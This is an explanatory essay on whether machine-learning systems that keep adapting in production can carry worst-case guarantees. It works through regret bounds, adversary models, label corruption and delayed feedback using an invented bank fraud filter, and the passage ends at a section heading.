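# Worst-case guarantees for systems that keep learning in production

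## What a guarantee promises, and why adaptation seems to rule it out

Online adaptation means changing a deployed machine learning system's parameters, thresholds or choices in response to the data it receives in use. The more common practice is to train a model on past data, freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), test the frozen model and release it. To improve the model, engineers repeat the procedure. A system that adapts online has no final version to test. Its operators accept this because customers, equipment and opponents keep changing after release.

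A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds for every case in a stated set, such as every input, every sequence of data or every permitted change to the model. Engineers and regulators want such guarantees where one bad case can do serious harm and testing cannot cover every case. There is a plausible argument that a system that adapts online cannot have a worst-case guarantee. Judging that argument depends on being clear about what is being guaranteed, and for which system.

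### A filter that keeps learning

Theorists describe a learning system as a series of T rounds. In each round the system receives an input, acts, and gets feedback, either immediately or later. In the standard model, as *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines it, the learner chooses among n "experts", which can be any sources of advice, such as rival scoring rules. It picks one based on its current memory state. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1 for every expert, incurs the loss of the one it picked, and updates its memory state using a rule that stays the same in every round.

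Suppose a bank's payment-fraud filter handles a million transactions a day. It must approve or block each one within 50 milliseconds, and it receives the true labels ("fraud" or "genuine") about 30 days later, so about 30 million decisions are waiting for their labels at any moment. Suppose also that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and that the filter misses a fifth of the frauds and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the genuine payments.

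The 30-day delay is a simplification. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operators of a real card-fraud system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority within a week to ten days. Genuine payments can take longer to confirm. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) reports that their labels mostly arrive after a fixed period. Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the examples of credit underwriting and medical screening, where outcomes become known only for the candidates the model accepted. A real bank has the same problem with payments it blocked, but the invented bank eventually gets every label.

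### Four parts of a promise

The guarantee "The filter errs on at most 1% of payments" does not specify what property is promised, over what period, whether the promise is certain or holds with a stated probability, or which cases it covers.

The overall error rate can be a poor property to guarantee. At the rates above, the filter makes 5,195 errors a day: it approves 200 frauds and blocks 4,995 genuine payments. These errors are 0.52% of all payments, well within the promised limit, but 86% of the payments it blocks are genuine. A filter that approved everything would have an even lower error rate, 0.1%, and would catch no fraud. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) therefore sets separate limits on the share of fraud among approved payments and the share of genuine payments among blocked ones. It also reports the money at stake, because an error rate counts small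 and large frauds equally.

The overall error rate also changes with the share of fraud, even when the model stays the same, a problem that Prati and de Faria analyse. If a wave of attacks raised that share from 0.1% to 5%, the invented filter would err on 1.48% of payments and exceed its guaranteed limit, even though it would recognise both fraudulent and genuine payments as well as before. Prati and de Faria prefer to monitor recall (the fraction of frauds caught) and specificity (the fraction of genuine payments let through), because neither changes when only the share of fraud does. However, a short monitoring window can contain no fraud, which makes recall zero divided by zero, and software that fills in a 0 or a 1 then produces sudden, meaningless jumps.

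As for time, a single payment is either right or wrong, so a 1% error rate cannot hold on every round. The nearest equivalents are a 1% limit on the probability of error at each payment, or a hard constraint, which must hold at every round, so good behaviour later cannot make up for a violation. "The filter never approves a payment from a card reported stolen" is a hard constraint. A long-term constraint has to hold only in total or on average. The 1% promise permits 10,000 errors a day if it is a daily limit. As a yearly limit it permits 3.65 million, which could all occur in less than four days if the filter got every payment wrong. A promise about the long-run average, the limit as T grows, does not restrict errors in any finite period. One useful intermediate guarantee, from *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026), bounds the average loss over the most recent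 N rounds and has to hold for every such window as time goes on.

A probabilistic guarantee can apply to each day separately or to all days jointly. Suppose the daily limit holds "with probability 95%". If that applies to each day separately, the bank should be prepared for about 18 bad days a year, whereas if it applies jointly, there is a 95% chance of no bad days. Lamaakal and colleagues prove a joint guarantee, in which the bound is valid at all times up to T with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. Deng obtains a joint guarantee by dividing δ among all the checks. The share for period t shrinks like 1/t², so the shares add up to no more than δ however long the system runs.

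The probability in the bound of Lamaakal and colleagues comes from the system's own random choice of which recent cases to have labelled. The bound holds however the data drift, so long as the sampling is uniform. For the fraud filter, investigators would have to check a sample of payments within a day or two. Otherwise the "recent" window is a month old, and the bound describes the filter as it was a month ago.

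Assumptions enter in the last part, the cases covered. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). In their scheme, a proof establishes an abstract guarantee about a model and the data used to build it, and an assumption links the model to the real system and its surroundings. If the abstract guarantee and the assumption both hold, the operational guarantee follows. If the assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the running system. Their example is "no distribution shift", the assumption that data met in use follow the same distribution as the training and calibration data. They also found that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural components explicitly.

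Any proof for the fraud filter needs an assumption of this sort about labels that nobody has seen, and Deng shows why. Suppose two worlds share all the payments, scores and labels the bank has observed so far, but today's automatic decisions are all correct in the first and all wrong in the second. The bank's procedure has the same information in both worlds, so it acts identically. If it certifies that today's error rate is below some limit short of 100%, the certificate is false in the second world.

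Deng supplies an explicit allowance, a maximum rate at which the risk may have grown since the audited payments took place. Suppose the bank declares that the share of fraud among approved payments can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, and its audited payments are 40 days old on average. The allowance then takes up 0.4 points of a 1% limit, so the audits have to establish a rate of 0.6% or less. If the true drift is 0.03 points a day, the filter behaves the same, but the bank's assumption is wrong and the proved limit rises by a known amount, to 1.8%.

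### Who chooses the data

Proofs about learning systems usually make one of three assumptions about where the data come from. One is that the data are random, meaning that they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Payments on quiet weekdays might come close to this.

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole data sequence before the learner starts. The sequence can be arbitrarily difficult, with a new type of fraud every week, but it doesn't respond to what the learner does. An adaptive adversary chooses the next data after seeing what the learner has done so far. For example, a fraud ring might try small payments, note which ones the bank blocks, and design the next batch accordingly. In the expert model, an adaptive adversary's choice can depend on the learner's past picks but not its current one, so picking at random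 gives the learner some protection.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes an oblivious adversary as having no memory of the learner's actions and an adaptive adversary as having unlimited memory. It also emphasizes that strong bounds are possible without assuming any randomness in the data. A guarantee is more useful when it covers a wider set of opponents, but some quantities lose their meaning as that set grows. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that the usual measure of regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, is inadequate against an adaptive adversary. For example, a fraud ring would have sent different payments to a different filter, so the payments it actually sent don't show how that other filter would have performed.

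### What falls short of a worst-case guarantee

Readers of a product description can mistake several weaker statements for a worst-case guarantee. One is a test result, such as "the filter erred on 0.52% of last month's labelled payments". This describes only those payments. Extending it to next month's payments requires an added assumption, typically that the data are i.i.d. and the filter does not change.

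An average-case bound can be proved, but it covers only the mean over a set of cases, so some of those cases can still go badly. Slides by Matni, Pappas and Recht, *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, compare ways to design a controller for a machine whose dynamics are known only to lie in some set of plausible models. Robust control picks the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over that set, while domain randomization picks the one with the lowest average cost. Matni and colleagues rate both as reliable when data are scarce, but they describe the robust controller's performance as overly conservative. A worst-case guarantee has to allow for the least favourable model in the set, even if that model is very unlikely to be the true one.

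An operator can commit to a service target, such as "99% of payments get an answer within 50 milliseconds", without proving that the system will meet it. The operator measures whether the system met the target and may pay a penalty if it didn't. A hard deadline, which the system must never miss, would need a proof covering the slowest possible run.

A worst-case guarantee can involve chance. For example, the bound from Lamaakal and colleagues holds with probability 1−δ for any data that arrive, because the only randomness it relies on is sampling the operator controls.

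### The incompatibility argument

The case against having both adaptation and guarantees has three premises:

1. A worst-case guarantee is a proof about a fixed function.
2. Online adaptation changes the function, on data that nobody controls.
3. Proving the property again after each change takes longer than a production system has.

Therefore a system that adapts in production cannot carry a worst-case guarantee.

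Something close to the first premise shapes official practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Under its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, each new version of a learned system goes through safety assurance before use. The roadmap states that for learning systems "it is not possible to qualify each version", and it leaves them as a research topic.

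The second premise is hard to reject in the fraud case, because the fraud ring's payments end up in the filter's training data. Training can also weaken the filter without anyone intending it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) discusses catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while it learns a new one. For example, a month of labels dominated by gift-card fraud could make the filter worse at catching an older trick.

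Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also support the third premise, writing that complete re-validation after an update is often impractical because it takes too much computing, time is limited or the old training data are unavailable. For large general-purpose models, even a single proof may be impractical. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that engineers who apply formal verification directly to such models face severe problems with scale and with specifying what to prove. The time available for each proof depends on how often the system is updated. If the invented filter changed after every label, a new proof would be due every 86 milliseconds on average, whereas one update a night would leave a whole day. Faster computers would help with the proof but could not supply the missing labels, so a new check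 of the error rate would still rely on payments at least 30 days old.

Adaptation is only partly responsible for this difficulty. Deng's two-worlds proof concerns a frozen scoring model, so even if the bank stopped all learning tomorrow, it still could not certify the day's error rate without an assumption about unseen labels. A fixed function is enough to guarantee properties of the function alone, such as never approving a payment from a card on the stolen list. But an error rate also depends on the payments, which change even when the filter doesn't.

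Each premise can be denied, though whether the remaining promise is worth having depends on the kind of guarantee. One can deny the first by proving something about the learning rule, which stays fixed while the parameters change. Regret bounds do this, and the FAA likewise concludes that assurance of a learning system must address the learning itself. One can deny the second by restricting in advance what any data can do to the function. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this by defining a safe update mechanism as one that keeps a chosen measure of performance within its limit for every possible new dataset. One can deny the third by making the check need so little computation that it can run alongside the learning. This is similar in spirit to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which proposes verification as a continuous process. Another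 way to deny the third is to hand over to a fixed fallback whenever the check has not yet succeeded.

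## Regret: a bound that holds for any sequence of data

Regret bounds are guarantees about the learning rule, not any one model, so the first premise of the incompatibility argument does not apply to them. They hold for every sequence of data, including one designed by an opponent.

These bounds limit regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose the bank runs ten fraud models side by side and chooses which one to follow for each payment, and its loss is the number of errors it makes. If the bank makes 6,000 errors in a million payments, and the best of the ten models would have made 5,195 on the same payments, the regret is 805. The bank doesn't need to know in advance which model will do best.

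### Multiplicative weights

The standard algorithm for this problem is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge:

1. Give each of the N models a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick one model at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. When the losses arrive, multiply every model's weight by e^(−η × its loss). The learning rate η is a positive number that the operator chooses in advance.
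4. Return to step 2.

The proof of its regret bound uses W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. If the best model ends with a total loss of L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), so the final W is at least e^(−ηL*).

W also cannot stay too large. Each round multiplies it by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the models, where each model counts in proportion to its chance of being picked. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), where h is the learner's expected loss in that round. After T rounds, with H as the learner's total expected loss, W is at most N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8). Combining the two limits on W, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

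H − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

A higher learning rate reduces the first term, which is the regret from starting without knowing which model is best, but increases the second, which is the regret from reacting too strongly to single rounds. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that the best learning rate makes the two terms equal. This rate is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes √((T ln N)/2).

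For N = 10 models and T = 1,000,000 payments, η is about 0.0043, so one error reduces a model's weight by about 0.43%. Each term of the bound is about 536.5, so the bound is about 1,073 extra losses, or about 0.001 per payment. Using 100 models would raise it only to about 1,517. Quadrupling the number of payments doubles the total bound and halves the bound per payment.

The derivation's only assumption about the data is that losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound therefore holds even against a fraud ring that studies the bank's past decisions, although, as Arora and colleagues point out, the ring might have sent different payments if the bank had used a different filter. The bound is on expected loss, and the actual loss varies with the random picks. By Azuma's inequality, this variation adds more than 1,224 errors in a million rounds with probability at most 5%.

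An operator who doesn't know T can lower the learning rate over time. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) cites a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, which holds for every T at once and is about 41% higher than the bound for a known T.

The bank also has to learn how all ten models would have done on each payment. If it learns only how the model it followed did, this is called bandit feedback. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes an algorithm for this case called EXP3, which divides each observed loss by the probability of picking the model that revealed it. This makes the loss estimates correct on average, even for rarely picked models. The estimates are noisier, and the bound rises to √(2TN ln N), or about 6,786 for the bank. A real bank partly has this problem with the payments it blocks.

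### The unavoidable part

No algorithm can do much better than multiplicative weights in the worst case. Suppose an independent fair coin flip decides whether each model's loss on each payment is 0 or 1. Over T payments, the expected total loss is T/2 for any learner and for each model. Regret compares the learner with the model that has the lowest total in hindsight, and the expected lowest total among N models is below T/2. With ten models and a million payments, it is about 769 below 500,000. Every algorithm therefore has an average regret of about 769 on these sequences, and its regret on at least one sequence must be at least that large. The best possible algorithm's worst-case regret is between about 769 and 1,073, the upper bound for multiplicative weights.

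As N and T both grow, this gap closes, and the luckiest model's advantage approaches √((T ln N)/2). Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, prove a version for finite N and T that has the same limit. Their formula is too loose to help the bank because it gives a negative number for ten models.

The random picks are essential. Follow-the-leader, a simpler rule, always uses the model with the smallest total loss so far. De Rooij and colleagues give two sequences of losses on which it fails: ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for one model, and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for the other. After the first round, the current leader is always the model about to err, so the rule errs on nearly every round. Each model errs on only about half of them, so the rule's regret is about T/2. An opponent can do this to any rule without randomness, because it can compute the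 rule's next pick.

### What a small regret permits

A regret bound limits the total number of extra errors, but not when they occur. If the bank runs the algorithm for a year, or 365 million payments, the bound is about 20,500 extra errors, which is under 0.006% of payments. But all of these errors could fall on the same day, and that would be about twice the 10,000 errors that a 1% daily limit allows. Regret bounds of this kind cannot enforce a hard constraint, which needs the methods described two sections later.

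The bound is also relative to the best model. If the best of the ten models errs on 30% of payments, an algorithm that errs on 30.1% still satisfies the bound. Whether the regret is small depends on what the losses count. A day's million payments contain only 1,000 frauds, so with 1,073 extra errors the bank could miss every one.

Sharper bounds help here because the √T rate describes the case where even the best model is wrong about half the time. De Rooij and colleagues quote an earlier bound that shrinks when the best model's loss is close to zero. If the best model makes 5,195 errors a day, that bound allows about 526 extra errors. The bound for their own algorithm, AdaHedge, has a leading term half as large, but several hundred extra errors are still a lot compared with 1,000 frauds.

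The most serious weakness appears when the best choice changes over time. Suppose there are two models and a million payments. Model A is always right in the first half and always wrong in the second, while model B does the opposite, so each makes 500,000 errors. Multiplicative weights soon settles on A and makes about 300 errors in the first half. In the second half it stays with A until A's error count catches up with B's, which takes until the end, so it errs on almost every payment. Its total is about 500,000 errors and its regret is about zero, even though a bank that switched from A to B halfway through would have made no errors.

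Dynamic regret, one of two stronger notions for such cases, compares the learner with a sequence of choices, one for each round. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) treats models whose parameters vary continuously and whose loss is a convex function of them, meaning the loss surface is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. The difficulty of the comparison sequence is measured by its path length P, the total distance its parameters move. If D is the greatest distance between two permitted settings and L limits how steeply the loss can change, the regret bound over T rounds is of order L√(T(D² + 2DP)).

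The learner can use online gradient descent, which after each round moves the parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced that round's loss. The right step size depends on P, which nobody knows in advance. Orabona therefore runs several copies with different step sizes, only 13 for a million rounds, and combines them with a form of multiplicative weights.

With D and L both equal to 1, so that losses in a round differ by at most 1, the full bound for a million rounds is about 3,800 if the comparison never moves. If the comparison crosses the whole permitted range 100 times, the bound is about 23,500, or 2.4% of that maximum per round. If it crosses 10,000 times, the bound is about 214,000, or 21% per round. Because the bound doesn't rely on predicting change, it grows as fast as T when the best choice moves by a fixed amount in every round, and it then guarantees little.

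Interval regret, also called strongly adaptive regret, applies the ordinary definition to every unbroken stretch of rounds. It would rule out the failure with models A and B, because on the second half alone, the learner is compared with B. Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combine it with dynamic regret in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs*. They assign a learner to each of many intervals, let it act only during its own interval, and use another algorithm to weight the active learners. The resulting bound holds on every interval and depends on that interval's length and path length. It also includes a penalty for changing decisions, since frequent changes can bring switching costs or instability in practice.

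The guarantees are still weak over short intervals. Even if the bank had tuned multiplicative weights for one stretch of 100 payments, the bound would allow about 11 extra errors. Interval bounds allow more because they include additional logarithmic factors. They can give a useful guarantee over a day or a week, but almost none over the next few payments.

### Thresholds on a line

The bound for multiplicative weights contains ln N, so it is useless when there are infinitely many models to compare with, which can happen even when the models are very simple. Suppose the filter gives each payment a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a cut-off, which can be any number in that range. Suppose also that some cut-off separates fraud from genuine payments perfectly.

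If the payments are random, the cut-off is easy to learn. After 1,000 labelled payments, it must lie between the highest genuine score and the lowest fraudulent one, and on average about 0.2% of new payments fall into that gap.

In the same problem, an adversary can make the filter err on every round. It first sends a payment with a score of 0.5. If the filter approves the payment, the adversary labels it fraud, so the true cut-off must be below 0.5, and the next score is 0.25. If the filter blocks the payment, the adversary labels it genuine, and the next score is 0.75. Each round halves the range of possible cut-offs but never empties it, so some cut-off would have been right every time. A filter that guesses at random still errs on about half the rounds, since the adversary can choose its labels by coin flip.

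The Littlestone dimension of a class of models equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that doesn't use randomness, when some model in the class is always right. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) defines it with a binary tree in which each node holds an input and the node's two branches stand for the two possible labels. The class "shatters" the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some model in the class gives exactly the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

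For cut-offs on a line, this dimension is infinite, but the VC dimension, which governs learning from random data, is 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of cut-offs cannot label two scores in every way, because no cut-off can block the lower one and approve the higher one.

A class of models is learnable against an unrestricted adversary exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. If no model in the class is always right, the unavoidable regret grows roughly like the square root of the product of T and the dimension. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds of this form for a robust version of the problem, which uses its own variant of the dimension. The two bounds differ by a logarithmic factor.

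Blanchard and Kpotufe call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived", but a cut-off on a single score has infinite dimension only if it can be set with infinite precision. If the bank rounds the cut-off to one of a million values, the adversary can force only 19 mistakes by halving. Rounding helps less when a model has many parameters, because each parameter multiplies the number of possible combinations.

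### Adversaries with less control

Another reply is to limit the adversary. In the smoothed model, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input, and the input is then drawn at random from it. To keep the distribution from being too concentrated, the model caps its density at 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution, where σ is between 0 and 1. This defeats the halving trick. If σ is 0.01 and the range of possible cut-offs has shrunk to a width of 0.0001, each payment has at most a 1% chance of falling inside it.

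With this limit, online learning becomes nearly as easy as learning from random data. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022) report a regret of about √(dT ln(1/σ)), ignoring logarithmic factors in T. The bound depends on the VC dimension d, so an infinite Littlestone dimension no longer matters. This holds even when the adversary adapts to everything the learner has done. However, the regret of their computationally efficient algorithms rises more quickly as σ shrinks.

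Blanchard and Kpotufe study a more general limit on the adversary, which must choose each round's distribution from a permitted set. Roughly, learning fails only if the adversary can keep placing a noticeable share of the data where the models still in contention disagree. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cut-off, they find that an adaptive adversary can prevent learning only if an oblivious one can. They also find that one algorithm works for every permitted set that allows learning, even if the operator doesn't know which set applies. They determine whether regret per round goes to zero but don't try to find the best rates.

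Whether such limits are realistic depends on what the opponent controls. Smoothness is plausible for a sensor reading, because noise alters the effect of an attacker's action before the number reaches the system. Smoothness is doubtful for the amount of a payment, which a fraud ring can set to the cent. If the bank relies on it anyway, the guarantee again depends on an assumption about the outside world, though a much weaker one than i.i.d. data.

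### Poisoned feedback

An opponent can also corrupt the labels. A fraud ring might report its own genuine payments as fraud, so that the bank penalizes models that classified them correctly. Let the total corruption C be the sum over all rounds of the largest change the opponent makes to any model's loss.

Multiplicative weights tolerates this without modification, because its bound holds for any reported losses. The learner's true total loss differs from its reported total by at most C, and the same holds for the best model. The regret on the true losses is therefore at most √((T ln N)/2) + 2C. If the ring corrupts 500 labels among the bank's million payments, the bound rises from 1,073 to 2,073.

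Algorithms that assume random data can be much more fragile. UCB1, a popular algorithm for bandit feedback, estimates each model's success optimistically by adding a margin to its average so far. The margin shrinks with more trials of that model. UCB1 then follows the model with the highest estimate. Suppose one of two models is right on 90% of payments and the other on 60%. On random data that no one has manipulated, the textbook's bound limits UCB1 to about 280 extra errors in a million rounds, while the bound for EXP3 is about 1,665.

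Suppose an opponent falsifies the better model's results so that it appears to be right only 10% of the time. UCB1 has no randomness, so the opponent knows when it will try that model. By the same theorem, UCB1 tries a model that appears this much worse only about 336 times. Fewer than 336 false results therefore keep UCB1 on the worse model for nearly all of the million rounds, causing about 300,000 extra errors. EXP3 picks at random, so an opponent that must choose its changes before each pick can add at most 2C to the regret.

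Corruption-robust bandit algorithms are designed to achieve the low regret that random data allow when C is zero, with a penalty that grows steadily with C. Some penalty is unavoidable. For example, if one model is always right and the other always wrong, an opponent who makes them look identical for the first C rounds will cause any learner to make about C/2 errors on average in those rounds.

A related aim is to do well on both purely random and purely adversarial data without knowing in advance which will come. The algorithm Tsallis-INF does this for bandit feedback. According to the 2025 textbook, its worst-case regret is of order √(TN), which matches the lower bound. Orabona's book covers its guarantee for both kinds of data.

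When the learner observes every model's loss, follow-the-leader performs very well on random data. Its regret is at most the number of times the leading model changes, which is finite if one model is better than the rest. De Rooij and colleagues wanted to keep this advantage without the collapse on adversarial data. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge, and its regret stays within a constant factor of the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and AdaHedge's bound. Running multiplicative weights over the two strategies does not achieve this, because the combination itself can add √T to the regret. For an operator, worst-case protection therefore need not add much regret when nobody is attacking.

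### Neural networks

Most systems that adapt in production today contain neural networks trained by gradient descent. The standard bound of order √T for online gradient descent requires convex losses, but a network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025), which proposes a method for updating forecasting networks as data arrive, therefore uses the convex theory only as inspiration.

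*Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) cites a known result that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T on nonconvex losses in general. The paper studies an exception, losses that become convex after a change of variables, and examines when gradient descent regains the √T rate on them. Some problems in neural network training have this structure, but an operator would have to show that a particular network does.

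*Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (2026) analyses an idealised, extremely wide network. It obtains constant regret under a strong convexity condition, which usually requires a heavy penalty on large parameters. Without this condition, and with data that keep changing, regret is expected to grow in proportion to T, and the paper derives only the rate of growth.

Other results concern what any learner could achieve with a network, regardless of the training method. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) considers networks whose neurons output only plus or minus, and assumes at first that some such network labels every example correctly. Even when the network has one input and one output neuron, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes, for the same reason as with cut-offs on a line. The paper therefore assumes a minimum distance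 γ, called the margin, between every example and the dividing line of every neuron in the first layer. The number of mistakes can then be kept finite, but for some networks it is exponential in the number of network inputs.

Either of two further assumptions removes the dependence on the number of inputs. If every neuron in a network of depth L has the margin γ, the bound is roughly 1/γ^(4L+2). For three layers and a margin of 0.1, that is 10^14 mistakes, which exceeds the number of payments the invented bank would handle in 270,000 years. If the labels depend on only k hidden combinations of the inputs, the bound is roughly (1.5/γ)^(k+2). With k = 2 and the same margin, that is about 50,000 mistakes over the system's whole life, which could be a useful guarantee.

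Daniely and colleagues also let the adversary change the correct label on an unknown number of rounds. If M is the bound on mistakes when every label is correct, the regret is then about √(MT). For M = 50,000 and a year of the bank's payments, that is a regret of about 4.3 million errors, or 1.2% of payments, ignoring constants and logarithms. They designed their algorithms for the proof, and the theorems don't cover a network that an engineer updates by gradient descent.

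One way to use regret bounds with neural networks is to freeze every layer except the last and adapt only that layer. The last layer combines fixed features linearly, so with a suitable loss function the problem is convex and the √T bound for online gradient descent applies. The bound is relative to the best last layer for those features, which may perform poorly if the features are out of date.

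The other way is to treat whole networks as the models in multiplicative weights. The proof doesn't depend on how the models work internally, so they can be of any kind and can even keep training. However, the running time grows in proportion to N, the number of models, as Hazan and Koren note in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015). For ten networks that is manageable. The bank could include last year's frozen and fully tested filter among the ten. If labels arrived immediately, adaptation could then add at most about 20,500 expected errors a year to what the frozen filter would have made on the same payments. At 5,195 errors a day, the frozen filter would make about 1.9 million a year, so adaptation could increase the bank's expected errors by at most about 1%.

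## Delayed feedback, limited memory and limited computation

The proof of the regret bound for multiplicative weights relies on three assumptions: each label arrives before the next payment, the bank can store a running total for every model, and it has time to update all the totals. The invented bank is far from meeting the first. If labels arrived immediately, choosing among ten models would cause at most about 20,500 extra errors a year. A 30-day delay raises that bound to about 112 million, or 31% of all payments.

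### Delay

Suppose every label arrives d rounds late. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes how to adapt any ordinary online learner to this delay, extending a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. The bank runs d+1 separate copies of the learner in rotation. By the time a copy's turn comes again, the label for its previous payment has arrived, so each copy runs as if there were no delay. Each copy handles T/(d+1) of the T payments. If the ordinary learner's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), the total regret is at most (d+1) × f(T/(d+1)). For multiplicative weights with K models, this bound is √(T(d+1) ln K / 2).

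No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An opponent can divide the rounds into blocks of d+1 and keep each model's loss the same throughout a block. Labels from a block arrive too late to use within it, so the learner effectively makes only T/(d+1) decisions, each counting for d+1 rounds of loss.

The bank takes about 2.7 years to handle a billion payments. Over that period, with ten models, the bounds are:

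| Labels arrive after | Delay in payments | Bound on extra errors per payment |
|---|---|---|
| no delay | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 86 seconds | 1,000 | 0.0011 |
| 1 day | 1 million | 0.034 |
| 30 days | 30 million | 0.19 |

Papers usually give only the order of growth, √(T(d+1) ln K), without the factor of ½. That formula gives 0.0015 for a delay of 1,000 payments and 0.26 for 30 days.

Even the 86-second delay allows slightly more extra errors than there are frauds. At 30 days, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because each of the 30 million copies learns from only 33 payments. A better algorithm would not fix this, because every algorithm has an average regret of about 0.13 per payment if the opponent sets each model's loss in each block by a fair coin flip. With the 30-day delay, the bound would take about 95,000 years to fall to 0.001 per payment.

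Delay does much less harm on random data. If payments are i.i.d., month-old labels are as informative as new ones, and the delayed learner has the same expected loss on payment t as an undelayed learner has on payment t−d. The delay therefore only adds one month of uninformed choices. If a randomly picked model's error rate is one percentage point higher than the best model's, that month adds 300,000 errors, however long the filter runs. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes the same difference for bandit feedback, where the regret added by delay grows with T on adversarial data but not on random data.

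Running 30 million copies would also take a lot of memory. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) uses a single learner that processes labels in the order they arrive. The paper splits the learner's regret into its regret without delay and a term for how far its predictions drift while labels are pending. Smaller steps reduce the drift. For convex losses, the regret bound grows like √T plus the square root of the total delay over all rounds, and the operator doesn't need to know the delays in advance. If a few labels take extremely long, the learner can skip those rounds, each of which adds at most about 1 to the regret.

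Some kinds of structure reduce the harm from delay. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. For such losses, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) proves a bound on the order of the smaller of two quantities: the largest number of pending labels times ln T, and the square root of the total delay. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the first quantity is about 21,000 over a billion rounds, and the second is about a million. With a delay of 30 million rounds, the first quantity is larger until the bank's system has run for about 45 years, so curvature doesn't improve the bound before then.

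Delay also adds little regret when two copies of the right algorithm play each other. Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, study games in which one player's loss is the other's gain and the losses vary smoothly with both players' actions. If both players use their algorithm, each one's regret is at most a constant times the largest number of pending rounds plus one, a bound that doesn't grow with T. This could help an engineer who trains two systems against each other. But a bank can't expect a fraud ring to use the same algorithm, and against an arbitrary opponent the regret bound has the usual square-root form.

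### Tracking a few outcomes

The bank could shorten the delay by paying investigators to settle some payments within a day. Suppose the investigators can keep at most C cases open at once. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy work out how much regret such a limit adds in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025). For a fixed delay d, their algorithm divides the payments into batches of about d/(C−1), follows one model throughout each batch, and tracks one randomly chosen payment per batch.

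When each label reveals how every model would have done, a constant C is enough to keep the regret at the order of √(T(d+1) log K), however long the delay d. This is because the delay means the learner effectively makes only about T/(d+1) separate decisions, and a few labels per delay period provide enough information to make them.

The constants still matter, because the sampling term in the theorem's bound is 4/√(C−1) times the delay term. With a one-day delay, checking 100 payments a day makes the sampling term 40% as large as the delay term, and checking 10,000 makes it 4% as large. The theorem's constants are also larger than those in the table above. With 100 checks a day, the whole bound is about 0.2 extra errors per payment.

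Under bandit feedback, each label reveals less, so the learner needs more of them. A capacity of about K/log K or d, whichever is smaller, is enough. For ten models, K/log K is about 4, ignoring constants. With full feedback and varying delays, a capacity of order log T is enough. In one version, the learner gives each case a random time limit and closes it if the label hasn't arrived by then. Labels with long delays arrive in time less often, so the learner gives more weight to those that do. All these results assume an oblivious adversary, so they don't cover a fraud ring that reacts to the bank's decisions.

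### The cost of changing decisions

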